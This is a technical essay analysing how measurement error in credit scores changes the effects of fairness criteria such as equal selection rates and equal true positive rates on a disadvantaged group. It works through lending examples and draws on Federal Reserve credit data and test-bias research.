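Suppose A is small enough that the lender leaves B's threshold alone and only has to raise A's true positive rate to B's. The lender accepts fewer members of A than it would with accurate scores if it believes it has reached that target sooner. This requires A's measured true positive rate to be higher than its real one *at the same selection rate*, which happens if, for example, the error reduces the apparent chance of repayment proportionally more for weak applicants than for strong ones.

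Liu and colleagues print the condition in reverse, with the true rate above the estimated one. This is probably a slip, because their proof relies on an argument that needs the opposite. The example from the previous section confirms it. Suppose the lender misreads only A's best borrowers, scoring them 4 instead of 5. The true rate is then above the measured one at every selection rate below 100 per cent, as the printed condition requires. But A's selection rate rises slightly, from 50.4 to 50.9 per cent. The best borrowers now make up a smaller share of the group's apparent repayers, so the lender has to go further down the list to reach 72 per cent of those repayers.

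Even the corrected condition is not enough when A is large, because the lender then also chooses the common rate. If A makes up 36 per cent of applicants and the lender mistakes only the 2s for 1s, A's selection rate rises from 30 to 44 per cent. This happens because A appears to have fewer repayers, so raising its true positive rate by a percentage point appears to cost the lender less. In a more general model, Liao and Naghizadeh also find cases where underestimation makes a lender lower the group's threshold under either criterion.

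### From fewer loans to a stronger case for the criteria

Proposition 4.1 compares each rule only with its own error-free version, so it can't show by itself that a criterion helps compared with unconstrained selection. It could even seem to be evidence against the criteria, since they too select fewer people than they would with accurate scores.

Liu and colleagues get from the proposition to their conclusion in a few sentences. Written out in full, the argument is:

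1. With accurate scores, unconstrained selection stops at or before the best rate for A, because the lender is stricter than the borrower's interest requires.
2. Underestimation lowers the unconstrained rate further.
3. The outcome curve stays the same, because the effect of a loan depends on the borrower's true score and the lender still accepts people in their true order.
4. Unconstrained selection therefore gives A a smaller average gain than before, and a wider range of selection rates would beat it.
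5. The criterion raises A's selection rate to somewhere inside that range.

The second step is the proposition, which assumes that the errors all run in one direction and that the lender trusts the scores. The third step assumes that the errors preserve the ranking of the group's members. The fifth step is an assumption about the criterion, and measurement error does not guarantee that it holds.

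### Every score one level too low

Suppose the lender in the constructed example, where A makes up a tenth of applicants, reads every score in A one level too low, so that a 5 is read as a 4. People with a true score of 1 drop to a new level, 0, where the lender still assumes a 20 per cent chance of repayment. They remain at the bottom, so the order within the group doesn't change.

Under *unconstrained selection*, the lender accepts applicants with measured scores of 4 and above. Only members of A with a true score of 5 reach that level, so the lender accepts 10 per cent of A, and the average change is $0.1 \times 63.75 = 6.4$ points.

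Under *equal selection rates*, when the rate is between 0.3 and 0.5, the next person in A appears to score 2 and the next person in B scores 4. The sum is $0.1 \times (-1.5) + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.075$, so the lender keeps raising the rate. Past 0.5, the next person in A appears to score 1 and the sum becomes $0.1 \times (-3) + 0.9 \times 0.25 = -0.075$, so the lender stops. It has accepted everyone in A with a true score of 3 or more, which is the best possible selection for the group.

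Under *equal true positive rates*, the lender believes that the share of A that would repay is

$$0.1 \times 0.85 + 0.2 \times 0.70 + 0.2 \times 0.50 + 0.5 \times 0.20 = 0.425,$$

when it is really 0.565. To match B's rate of 72 per cent, it looks for repayers who make up $0.72 \times 0.425 = 0.306$ of the group. Those who look like 4s and 3s supply 0.225. The other 0.081 must come from people who look like 2s, half of whom the lender expects to repay, so it accepts another 0.162 of the group. These people are really 3s and gain 7.5 points each on average, which brings the average change to $14.625 + 0.162 \times 7.5 = 15.8$.

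| Rule | Selection rate in A, accurate scores | Selection rate in A, scores too low | Average change, accurate scores | Average change, scores too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained selection | 0.30 | 0.10 | +14.6 | +6.4 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.60 | 0.50 | +12.4 | +16.1 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.504 | 0.462 | +16.0 | +15.8 |

Equal selection rates left A 2.3 points worse off than unconstrained selection when scores were accurate, but they leave it 9.8 points better off when scores are too low. Most of the change comes from unconstrained selection, which now does much worse for A because it refuses two-thirds of the people it should accept.

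When scores are too low, equal selection rates also do better than equal true positive rates, but only by 0.3 points. With accurate scores, equal selection rates put A's selection rate above the best rate for A, and the error lowers it to that rate. Equal true positive rates already put it close to the best rate, and the error leaves it slightly too low. The 0.3-point advantage depends on the error being about the right size to cancel the excess under equal selection rates.

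The lender now believes it meets the second criterion by reaching 72 per cent of good borrowers in both groups, but it reaches only 67 per cent in A. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) describes a similar gap in simulations where an institution equalises predicted outcomes under a fixed budget. The gap in true outcomes grew with the prediction error and levelled off at about 0.15. In the lending example, A still does much better than under unconstrained selection, despite the gap between groups.

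### How far the range widens

When scores are too low, the range of relative improvement widens from selection rates of 0.30 to 0.54, as with accurate scores, to rates of 0.10 to 0.72. The average change is 6.4 at a selection rate of 0.10, rises to 16.1 at 0.50, and falls to 8.6 at 0.70. Above 0.70 it falls by 105 points per unit of selection rate, so it returns to 6.4 after another $2.25/105 = 0.02$.

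The harm threshold stays at 0.78 because it depends only on the true effect of loans on A. Previously a criterion could overshoot the matching rate by 0.24 before it caused active harm, but now the margin is only 0.06. A criterion that selects enough people to cause relative harm is therefore now close to causing active harm too.

If the error is larger and the lender reads A's scores two levels too low, even the best borrowers look like 3s, and unconstrained selection refuses the whole group. Any selection rate between 0 and 0.78 is then an improvement. Both criteria give a rate of 0.30 and an average gain of 14.6 points.

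The widening also shows up in the group sizes for which equal selection rates help.

| A's share of applicants | Rate and effect, accurate scores | Rate and effect, scores one level too low |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/13 | 0.60, relative harm | 0.60, relative improvement |
| 1/13 to 1/7 | 0.60, relative harm | 0.50, relative improvement |
| 1/7 to 1/3 | 0.50, relative improvement | 0.30, relative improvement |
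| 1/3 to 3/5 | 0.30, no change | 0.30, relative improvement |
| Above 3/5 | 0.30, no change | 0.10, no change |

When scores are too low, the criterion does better than unconstrained selection at any share below three-fifths. In the top row, the lender makes the same loans to A in both cases, so the effect changes only because unconstrained selection has become worse.

Some researchers judge a policy by the gap between groups instead of the target group's gain. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) defines fairness as closeness of average scores, and notes that both criteria can widen the gap. In the example, every rule widens it because B gains more than A. When scores are too low, the gap grows by 25.1 points under unconstrained selection, 15.7 under equal true positive rates and 11.3 under equal selection rates. The last figure somewhat overstates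 how much equal selection rates help A, since about four points of the difference from unconstrained selection come from B gaining less.

### Errors that change the order

The proposition is about how many people the lender selects, so it depends only on the distribution of scores, but the outcome depends on which people the lender selects. A group's measured scores can be lower overall even if some members' scores are too high or the errors change how members rank.

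In the extreme case, the measured scores in the example could have the same low distribution but no connection to the true scores. Each rule would still select the same share of A, but at random. Lending to all of A would lower its average score by 22.9 points, so unconstrained selection, at a rate of 0.10, lowers it by 2.3 points, and equal selection rates, at 0.50, lower it by 11.4. Underestimation still causes under-selection, as the proposition states, but requiring equal selection rates now makes A worse off.

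A milder loss of order is likely on any real scale with a lowest score. Suppose the lender cannot tell true 1s from true 2s because both get the lowest score. The three results in the first table stay the same, since none of the rules approves borrowers with scores that low. But past a rate of 0.50, the lender would pick at random between the two, and each additional borrower would lose 78 points on average instead of 37.5. The range of relative improvement would end at 0.625 instead of 0.72, and active harm would begin at 0.71 instead of 0.78.

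Scores that are too low can also rank members of a group in the wrong order if some of them belong to a second undervalued group. *Selection in the Presence of Implicit Bias* (2022) models evaluators who mark such people down twice. If an evaluator values women at 90 per cent of their true score and members of a minority at 80 per cent, a minority woman with a true score of 100 appears as 72. A majority woman with a true score of 85 appears as 76.5 and ranks higher. A requirement to select more women would then select the weaker candidate first. The paper compares rules for each group separately with rules that also cover people who belong to both.

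The way an institution complies can also affect how candidates are ranked within a group. *Markovian Search with Ex-Ante Constraints* (Aminian, Manshadi and Niazadeh, 2025) studies employers who interview candidates one after another at a cost. The best policy for equalising hires shifts the estimated value of everyone in a group by the same amount, which preserves their ranking. The best policy for equalising interviews adjusts the cost of interviewing instead, which can change the ranking within a group.

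### Lenders that correct the error themselves

The argument also depends on the lender continuing to trust the scores, which a lender with good repayment records might not do. In the example, the members of A whom it accepts as 4s repay 95 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the 4s in B. If the lender concluded that A's scores were one level too low, it could lower A's cut-off by one level. This would restore the results for accurate scores, where equal selection rates cause relative harm. A lender that estimates repayment separately for each group, like the profit-maximising lender in the study by Hardt and colleagues, makes this correction automatically. Where the law forbids separate thresholds, the lender can't use them either to correct the error or to meet a fairness criterion.

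A lender's incentive to look for the error depends on how much the error lowers its profit. Under unconstrained selection, profit per 100 applicants falls from 28.3 to 27.8, a small loss because A is a small group. Liao and Naghizadeh argue that a fairness criterion increases the incentive to remove such errors, because it ties decisions about the majority to the minority's data. This holds under equal selection rates, where the error causes a larger loss, from 25.8 to 25.0. Under equal true positive rates, however, the lender has an incentive to keep the error, which raises profit from 27.2 to 27.4. The lender makes fewer unprofitable loans but still appears to comply if the regulator relies on the measured rates.

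Human evaluators may be less able to correct themselves. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit Bias*, model a hiring committee that divides every minority candidate's potential by a factor $\beta > 1$ (unrelated to the selection rate) and does not adjust for it. This bias preserves the order of minority candidates relative to one another, as the argument requires. They ask when the committee benefits from the Rooney Rule, a practice from American football that in this model requires at least one minority finalist. They measure the benefit by the finalists' total potential, not by the group's welfare.

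Candidates' potential follows a power law, $\Pr[Z \ge t] = t^{-(1+\delta)}$, so a few stand far above the rest. For two finalists and many applicants, Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that stronger bias always improves the rule's effect, but that the rule helps only once the bias passes a threshold. By their formula, with $\delta = 1$ and equally large groups, the rule helps only if the committee undervalues minority candidates by a factor of more than about 1.85. If the minority group is less than a quarter the size of the majority group, the rule does not help however strong the bias is, because the best of a small group is seldom as good as the second best of a much larger one.

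The lending example has a similar limit. Raising A's selection rate from 0.10 to 0.30 and leaving B's unchanged would restore the lender's full profit of 28.3. Both criteria go beyond that and leave the lender with less profit than unconstrained selection does, even though unconstrained selection uses wrong scores.

### Criteria that do not raise the selection rate

Requiring equal true positive rates can lower A's selection rate, as in the earlier example where 80 per cent of A score 5 and the rest score 1. Underestimation can make this worse. Suppose the lender in that example breaks even at a 60 per cent chance of repayment and A makes up a tenth of applicants.

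In this example, underestimating A's scores makes the criterion more harmful. With accurate scores, the criterion cuts A's selection rate from 80 to 78.75 per cent. If the lender reads A's scores one level too low, the strong applicants look like 4s, with a 67 per cent chance of repaying, so unconstrained selection still accepts all of them. The weak applicants appear certain not to repay. The lender therefore believes that it already accepts every good borrower in A, compared with 93.75 per cent in B. To equalise these shares, it cuts A's selection rate to 75 per cent.

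When several employers compete, an interview requirement can also reduce the total number of people hired from the group it targets. *Why the Rooney Rule Fumbles* (Farajollahzadeh et al.) shows this in a model where firms first choose whom to interview and then whom to hire. The group's strongest candidates gain, but the lower-ranked firm may replace borderline members of the group with borderline candidates from the other group.

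Other fairness criteria can move decisions in the wrong direction even with a single decision-maker. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) applies one such criterion to the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, requiring that the share of detained people who would reoffend be the same in each group. This requirement lowered the threshold for detaining non-Caucasian defendants, so the rule detained more of them.

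### Lenient lenders

Underestimating A's scores does not leave A worse off under unconstrained selection if the lender was already lending too much. Suppose a default costs the lender two-thirds of what a repaid loan earns, so that it breaks even at a 40 per cent chance of repayment. With accurate scores, it lends to the 70 per cent of A with a score of 2 or more, and the average gain is 8.6 points. If it reads their scores one level too low, it refuses people whose true score is 2, whom loans harm on average, and the gain rises to 16.1 points. This is the maximum of the outcome curve, so no criterion can improve on it. Equal selection rates would raise A's rate to 90 per cent and lower its average by 12.4 points.

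When lenders are lenient, like the accuracy-maximising models that Jorgensen and colleagues tested, evidence that a group's scores are too low is not enough reason to expect a fairness criterion to help that group.

### Over-selecting an underestimated group

Equal selection rates can give group A too many loans even when the lender underestimates A, because the lender sets the common rate partly by B's scores, which contain no error. As A's share of applicants shrinks, the lender's estimates of A have less effect on the common rate, which approaches the rate B would have without any criterion. If that rate is above A's harm threshold, equal selection rates will cause active harm to a small enough group A, however badly the lender underestimates it.

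One such case is the lender from the previous section who loses twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan. When A made up 5 per cent of applicants and scores were accurate, equal selection rates led the lender to select 80 per cent of A, just past the harm threshold, and the group lost 1.9 points. If every score in A is one level too low, the next person in A at that point looks like a 1 or a 0, and the lender decides whether to continue using the sum $0.05 \times (-1.4) + 0.95 \times 0.1 = 0.025$. The sum is still positive, so the lender again selects 80 per cent of A, and A again loses 1.9 points. If the lender can't tell the true 1s from the true 2s, A loses 7.3 points.

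Equal true positive rates do much better with this lender, although they caused relative harm when scores were accurate. When scores are too low, people who appear to score 1 or 0 look so unlikely to repay that the lender won't accept them to raise the true positive rate. Instead, it stops at 50 per cent of A and refuses some members of B. A gains 16.1 points on average, compared with 14.6 under unconstrained selection. The same error puts equal selection rates 18 points behind with this lender, although it put them ahead with the stricter one.

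## Scores that are too high, and how to tell the direction of error

If a lender overestimates everyone in group A, it makes at least as many loans to the group as it would with accurate scores. Liu and colleagues prove their proposition only for scores that are too low, but the same proof works with the inequality reversed, when the next person in line always looks at least as good as they are ($\hat Q_A(\beta) \ge Q_A(\beta)$). The result holds under unconstrained selection and under equal selection rates. Whether extra loans help A depends on how far the lender's selection rate with accurate scores would have been from the best rate for the group.

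### Every score one level too high

In the constructed example, A makes up a tenth of applicants. Suppose the lender reads every score in A one level too high, so that a 3 looks like a 4. People with a true score of 5 then appear at a new level, 6, where the lender still assumes a 95 per cent chance of repayment.

Under *unconstrained selection*, the lender accepts everyone in A who appears to score 4 or more. These are the people with a true score of 3 or more, who make up 50 per cent of the group. The average change is 16.1 points.

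Under *equal selection rates*, when the rate is between 0.5 and 0.6, the next person in A looks like a 3 and the next person in B is a 4. Their combined profit to the lender, weighted by group, is $0.1 \times (-0.5) + 0.9 \times 0.25 = 0.175$, so the lender continues to 0.6, where B also runs out of profitable borrowers. The additional tenth of A who receive loans have a true score of 2 and lose 37.5 points each on average, which reduces the group's gain to $16.125 - 3.75 = 12.4$.

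The lender believes that 74.5 per cent of A would repay, when the true figure is 56.5. Under *equal true positive rates*, it must match B's rate of 72 per cent, so it tries to accept repayers who make up $0.72 \times 0.745 = 0.536$ of A. It expects 0.455 to come from people who appear to score 4 or more. The other 0.081 must come from people who appear to score 3. The lender expects 70 per cent of them to repay, so it accepts another $0.081/0.7 = 0.116$ of the group. These people actually score 2, and the average gain falls to 11.8 points.

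| Rule | Selection rate in A, accurate scores | Selection rate in A, scores too high | Average change, accurate scores | Average change, scores too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained selection | 0.30 | 0.50 | +14.6 | +16.1 |
| Equal selection rates | 0.60 | 0.60 | +12.4 | +12.4 |
| Equal true positive rates | 0.504 | 0.616 | +16.0 | +11.8 |

Without a fairness criterion, the error helps A because the lender normally refuses people with a true score of 3, although loans help them on average. When it mistakes them for 4s, it accepts them. This puts unconstrained selection at the peak of the outcome curve, so neither criterion can improve on it. The lender's profit per 100 applicants falls from 28.3 to 27.3.

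The lender now selects the most people under equal true positive rates, which is usually the more cautious criterion. It thinks it selects 72 per cent of good borrowers in both groups, but it actually selects 82 per cent in group A.

### Larger overestimates

A larger error reverses the result again. The table shows A's selection rate and average change if the lender treats every level above 5 as a 5 but still accepts people from the highest score down.

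| Levels too high | Unconstrained selection | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30, +14.6 | 0.60, +12.4 | 0.504, +16.0 |
| 1 | 0.50, +16.1 | 0.60, +12.4 | 0.616, +11.8 |
| 2 | 0.70, +8.6 | 0.60, +12.4 | 0.665, +9.9 |
| 3 | 1.00, −22.9 | 0.60, +12.4 | 0.697, +8.7 |

When scores are two levels too high, the unconstrained lender accepts 70 per cent of A and 60 per cent of B. Both criteria then require it to lend to fewer members of A, which protects them from loans they are unlikely to repay. When scores are three levels too high, the unconstrained lender accepts everyone in A and causes active harm. It is stricter than the borrowers' interest requires, but this prevents active harm only if the scores are accurate.

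Equal selection rates give the same result in every row because group A is small, so group B's accurate scores determine the common rate. Equal true positive rates limit the damage less because the error also makes the lender overestimate how many good borrowers it has to reach.

With a more lenient lender, even a small overestimate hurts the group. The lender that loses only twice as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan already accepts the best 50 per cent of A when scores are accurate. If it reads them one level too high, it accepts 70 per cent, and A's average gain falls from 16.1 to 8.6 points. Requiring equal selection rates would then raise A's rate to 80 per cent and turn the gain into a loss of 1.9 points.

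### Black borrowers and recent immigrants in the credit data

The scores in the credit simulation come from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Federal Reserve staff linked people's credit records to Social Security data on race and other characteristics, and compared the records from June 2003 with those from December 2004. They converted the scores to ranks from 0 to 100, with 50 as the median. The average rank was 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people and 25.6 for Black people.

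The staff calculated how often people at each score fell seriously behind on their debts, and compared each group's rate with that average. Black borrowers fell behind more often than their scores predicted. On the broadest measure, which counts anyone at least 90 days late on an account or with a new debt-collection or public record, 65.9 per cent had a bad outcome, compared with a predicted 60.3 per cent. For new accounts, the figures were 21.7 and 18.3 per cent.

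Recent immigrants had bad outcomes less often than their credit scores predicted, by about 5 per cent on the broadest measure and over 25 per cent on a stricter measure of new accounts. The Federal Reserve attributes this to their short American credit histories, which make their files resemble those of young people, who tend to repay less reliably.

Liu and colleagues suggest that mismeasurement may explain these gaps. If it does, recent immigrants' scores are too low, as in the proposition, but the scores of Black borrowers, the target group in the simulation, are too high, so the argument from underestimation doesn't apply to them. The simulation doesn't show the effect of scores that are too high, because its lender knows each group's actual repayment rates. Real lenders in the United States use scores that by law can't be based on race. A lender that expects everyone with the same score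 to repay equally often will overestimate how often Black borrowers repay.

### Loan terms and missing information

Black borrowers had worse loans than white borrowers with similar scores, but the differences that the Federal Reserve staff could measure explained almost none of the gap in default rates. Black borrowers paid higher interest rates and took a larger share of their instalment loans from finance companies. The staff adjusted for the type of loan and lender, the amount and, where they could calculate it, the interest rate. The test is weaker for credit cards, because credit records don't include their interest rates. Cards were one of two products where Black borrowers had consistently and markedly higher default rates.

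Differences in circumstances could also contribute to the gap. Adjusting for age, sex, marital status, neighbourhood and estimated income reduced the gap on the broadest measure only from 5.6 to 4.7 percentage points, but the records had no information on wealth or employment history. In a separate survey from 2004, Black and Hispanic households had a median net worth of about 10 to 15 per cent of the white median, and recent unemployment was more common among them. Someone without savings may default after losing a job even if they have managed their debts as well as other people with the same score.

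Whether missing information counts as measurement error depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score that ignores savings could still be an accurate record of how people have paid their debts in the past. But the true score in the model represents the chance of repaying the next loan, and ignoring savings makes the score overstate that chance for people who have none. In that sense, missing information causes measurement error.

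The staff also checked whether the scoring formula used items in a credit file as stand-ins for race. They re-estimated their own scoring model using people of a single race, so that no item could play that role. The scores hardly changed, which suggests that any problem lies in what the files leave out or in random noise.

### How random noise can look like overestimation

Noise can make one group default more often at the same measured score even when both groups' scores are correct on average. Write the measured score as $X = T + E$, where $T$ is the true score and $E$ is an error that averages zero in each group and is unrelated to $T$. In a group with mean $\mu$, the best straight-line prediction of the true score is $\mu + b(X - \mu)$, with slope

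$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T, X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)} = r.$$

The second step holds because the error is unrelated to the true score, so only $T$ itself contributes to the covariance. The result is the score's *reliability*, $r$. Rearranging gives Kelley's formula, named after the statistician T. L. Kelley:

$$\text{expected true score} = r X + (1-r)\,\mu.$$

Suppose the reliability $r$ is 0.8 in both groups, and the average score is 600 in A and 650 in B. For a measured score of 620, the expected true score is $0.8 \times 620 + 0.2 \times 600 = 616$ in A and $0.8 \times 620 + 0.2 \times 650 = 626$ in B. Because 620 is above A's average and below B's, people with that score are more often lucky in A and unlucky in B. The 10-point difference is $1 - r$ times the 50-point difference in means, so it is the same at every measured score.

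The formula describes groups better than individuals. Brennan (2012), in *Regressed Score Estimates and Inconsistencies with Classical Test Theory*, points out that a person has one of these estimates for each group they belong to. If an applicant with a score of 620 belongs to one group with an average of 600 and another with an average of 660, the formula gives 616 using the first group and 628 using the second, with no rule for choosing between them.

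Noise could plausibly account for most of the gap for Black borrowers, without a large systematic error. In the Federal Reserve's data, 78.4 per cent of people in the bottom three-tenths of scores had a bad outcome, compared with 1.8 per cent in the top three-tenths, a fall of about 1.1 percentage points for each point of score. Black borrowers' average score was about 24 points below the overall average. If we assume a reliability of 0.8, their expected true scores would be about 5 points lower than those of people in general with the same measured score. That would add roughly 5 percentage points to their rate of bad outcomes, close to the actual gap of 5.6, though this is a rough estimate.

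The way scores changed over the 18 months also fits. Kelley's formula implies that a person's score tends to drift towards the average of their own group. Most white people's scores rose except in the top three-tenths of the distribution, while most Black people's scores rose only in the lowest tenth. Temporary setbacks such as illness could cause a similar drift, and the Federal Reserve suggests that these may last longer or happen more often in some groups.

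If Black borrowers' scores were simply too high, later defaults would probably lower the group's average. But almost every group's average barely changed. This slightly favours noise as the explanation, although 18 months is a short time, and scores also rise as old debts disappear from people's records.

Noise can't explain the results for recent immigrants. Foreign-born people as a whole had about the same distribution of scores as the general population, and recent immigrants had files like those of young people, whose scores are low. Noise should therefore have made recent immigrants perform about as predicted or worse. They performed better than predicted, so the evidence that their scores are too low is stronger than the evidence that Black borrowers' scores are too high.

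### Underestimation that outcome data can hide

A group can do worse than its scores predict even when those scores are too low. In the example with means of 600 and 650, suppose that A's measured scores are 5 points too low on average, so the group's true mean is 605. Someone in A with a measured score of 620 then has an expected true score of $605 + 0.8 \times 20 = 621$, while someone in B with the same measured score still has an expected true score of 626. Members of A will default more often than members of B with the same score, so a lender could wrongly conclude that A's scores are too high.

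In general, if A's scores are too low by $s$ points, the gap in expected true scores at the same measured score is

$$(1-r)(\mu_B - \mu_A) - s,$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the average measured scores. In the example, the gap disappears when $s$ is 10. The two groups then repay equally often at every score, and the scores look unbiased although they understate everyone in A by 10 points.

Researchers in educational testing met this problem decades earlier. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary called a test biased against a group if it consistently mispredicted the outcome it was designed to predict, such as college grades. According to *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (2018), she compared Black and white students and found little evidence that the SAT, an American admissions test, was biased in this sense. In *Errors of Inference Due to Errors of Measurement* (1971), Linn and Werts warn that Cleary's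 method, analysis of covariance, can lead to wrong conclusions if researchers ignore measurement error. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* cites them among critics who found shortcomings in Cleary's approach.

The method can also find bias where there is none. Myers (1975), in *Test Fairness*, constructed a hypothetical case that was fair by design and showed that analysis of covariance could introduce bias into it. Equating scores by percentile rank treated the groups fairly in the same case. Cleary's result is therefore useful evidence about prediction, but it can't establish that the SAT measured both groups equally well. With a noisy test and different group averages, equal predictions may mean the test understates the lower-scoring group, unless some other difference between the groups offsets the noise.

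Comparing how strongly scores correlate with outcomes in each group doesn't show whether one group's scores are too high or too low, because subtracting 30 points from every score in a group leaves its correlation unchanged. *Biased test items and differential validity* models a more complicated case, in which two groups have identical abilities but one takes a severely biased test. The correlations differed only slightly, and a standard study would have detected the difference barely more often than it would report a difference where none existed.

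Some checks don't use outcomes. Test developers look for *differential item functioning*, which means that people of equal ability in different groups have different chances of answering a question correctly. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) explains that flagging a question shows an association with group membership but not the cause, which could be unequal familiarity with the question's subject. The check also depends on a good measure of ability. If developers match people by total score and every question understates one group's ability equally, they will compare people of different ability and may find nothing wrong.

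### People whose outcomes nobody sees

A lender has to lend to people to learn whether they repay. In the constructed example, a lender that reads A's scores two levels too low refuses the whole group and gets no evidence of its mistake, while one that reads them two levels too high sees the defaults. A lender can therefore detect a large overestimate more easily than a large underestimate.

Selection can also reverse the apparent direction of an error. Suppose a lender expects 80 per cent of people with a certain score to repay. In group A, half the people with that score have savings and repay 90 per cent of the time, and the other half have none and repay 60 per cent of the time. The average is 75 per cent, so the score is too high for A. But if the lender also asks about savings and lends only to those who have them, it will record a repayment rate of 90 per cent, and the score will seem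 too low.

In the Federal Reserve's data, only 17.9 per cent of people in the bottom fifth of scores obtained new credit in the second half of 2003, and about 16.1 per cent of these new accounts defaulted. The Federal Reserve expects the default rate would have been higher if lenders had accepted more of these people, since lenders presumably chose the safer ones. Black and Hispanic people were more likely than white people with similar scores to have credit inquiries but no new loan, which Federal Reserve staff treated as a sign of refusal. If lenders screened Black applicants more strictly for risk, the gap on new accounts understates how much worse the group as a whole would have done, but not if the refusals were unrelated to risk.

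Employers face the same difficulty because they see job performance only for the people they hire. Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce simulated over three million combinations of conditions to see how statistical artefacts affect tests for bias in hiring. The conditions included this restriction to higher-scoring people, the reliability of test scores and performance ratings, and the difference in average scores between groups.

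The records of success can be wrong too. Federal Reserve staff checked for one source of inconsistent records by removing unpaid medical bills, utility bills and similar items. This reduced the gap for Black borrowers by only about 0.1 percentage points. They didn't check for mistakes in the records of ordinary loans.

### Real differences or artefacts

Outcomes may not show whether a group's scores are too high or too low, so people often rely on an assumption about whether the groups really differ. The Fordham Institute, an American education think tank, argues that gaps in admissions test scores reflect real differences in achievement and preparation. It points out that test developers screen questions for bias, and that the other parts of college applications that researchers have studied, including essays and recommendation letters, also show gaps. This is good evidence that the tests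 alone don't create the gaps, but weaker evidence that the gaps are the right size, because teachers, essay readers and tests could all undervalue the same students.

Part of the disagreement is over what "test bias" means. Warne, Yoon and Price (2014), in *Exploring the Various Interpretations of "Test Bias"*, distinguish five meanings, including differences between groups in average scores and in how well scores predict outcomes. A critic may therefore be correct to call a test biased because averages differ, while a defender is also correct that it predicts well for everyone.

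A difference can also be real and still result from injustice. If poor schools leave some students less prepared, an accurate test of preparation will show it. If past discrimination left a family without savings, its members may be more likely to default, and a default will still hurt them. A college that expects its teaching to make up for poor preparation may care more about potential, which an accurate measure of preparation can understate.

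Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, connect these assumptions to fairness criteria using two "worldviews" from Friedler and colleagues. Under "We're All Equal", groups do not differ in the quality that matters for the decision, so any difference in the data is an artefact. Under "What You See Is What You Get", the recorded data are correct. Yeom and Tschantz look for a criterion that stops a decision rule from making the gap in selection larger than the real gap between the groups but still permits perfectly accurate decisions.

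Equal selection rates meet both requirements if the groups are truly equal. If the groups differ, the criterion rules out perfect accuracy. In the constructed example, 56.5 per cent of A and 75 per cent of B would repay. Under Yeom and Tschantz's formula, a lender with equal selection rates could judge at most about 91 per cent of people correctly, averaged over the two groups, even if it knew exactly who would repay.

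If the records are correct, the argument favours equalised odds, which requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. But if the records are biased, a rule can satisfy equalised odds and still exaggerate the real gap. Yeom and Tschantz consider both worldviews unlikely in practice and propose a range of intermediate ones, in which the data are partly biased.

Their argument concerns the size of the gap in decisions, so it doesn't show which criterion makes A better off. To explore that with the constructed example, suppose the lender treats the original scores as accurate, so it accepts 30, 60 or 50.4 per cent of A depending on the rule. The table shows A's average change under three assumptions about the true scores.

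| Assumption about A's true scores | Unconstrained selection | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| The measured scores are correct | +14.6 | +12.4 | +16.0 |
| A's true scores have the same distribution as B's | +19.1 | +29.8 | +27.5 |
| The measured scores are one level too high | +5.6 | −12.4 | −2.3 |

The second row assumes that the error lowered A's scores without ranking anyone above a better borrower. The people who appear to score 4 or 5 are then all true 5s, those who appear to score 3 are true 4s, and those who appear to score 2 are an equal mix of true 4s and true 3s. In the third row, the people who appear to score 2 are true 1s, and lending to them causes active harm under both criteria.

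Because the gains and losses differ so much in size, a small doubt about the direction of error can change which rule is best on average. If only the first two assumptions are plausible, equal selection rates do better for A on average than unconstrained selection when the chance that the whole gap is an artefact is above about 17 per cent. If only the first and third are plausible, unconstrained selection does better on average than equal true positive rates when the chance that the scores are too high is above about 15 per cent.

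## Random error that is larger for one group

Random error in group A's scores lowers the group's outcome curve, because at every selection rate some loans go to people who are less likely to repay than others who were rejected. A uniform shift in scores leaves the curve unchanged, because the lender still accepts people in their true order.

### How noise lowers the outcome curve

Suppose a credit bureau mixes up its files, so that 40 per cent of the people in group A get the score of a randomly chosen member of that group. Everything else in the constructed example stays the same, and group A still makes up a tenth of applicants.

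The distribution of measured scores in A doesn't change, but each score is now less informative about the person who has it. A random member of A repays 56.5 per cent of the time and loses 22.9 points on average from a loan. The expected change for someone with measured score $x$ is therefore $0.6\,\Delta(x) - 0.4 \times 22.9$. This moves the estimate towards the group's average, as Kelley's formula does with a reliability of 0.6.

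| Measured score | Chance of repayment, accurate scores | Chance of repayment, noisy scores | Expected score change, accurate scores | Expected score change, noisy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.346 | −105.00 | −72.15 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.526 | −37.50 | −31.65 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.646 | +7.50 | −4.65 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.736 | +41.25 | +15.60 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.796 | +63.75 | +29.10 |

At a selection rate of $\beta$, the group's average change becomes

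$$\Delta\mu_A^{\text{noisy}}(\beta) = 0.6\,\Delta\mu_A(\beta) + 0.4\,\beta \times (-22.9).$$

The last term, without the factor of 0.4, is the result of lending at random. So the noisy curve is a weighted average of the accurate curve and a straight line, and it lies below the accurate curve at every selection rate except 0 and 100 per cent.

Its peak falls from 16.1 points to 6.0. The best selection rate falls from 50 to 30 per cent, because a loan to someone who appears to score 3 now does more harm than good on average. Active harm begins at a selection rate of 66 per cent instead of 78. A criterion therefore can't raise A's selection rate as far before it hurts the group, whereas when scores were too low, it could raise the rate further before it caused relative harm.

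### A fixed selection rate and a fixed threshold

The effect of noise depends on whether the institution fixes the share of people it selects or the threshold it uses. Lu and Smits (2026) compare these two cases in *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection*. They treat a person's assessment as their true value plus an error, and vary the size of the error.

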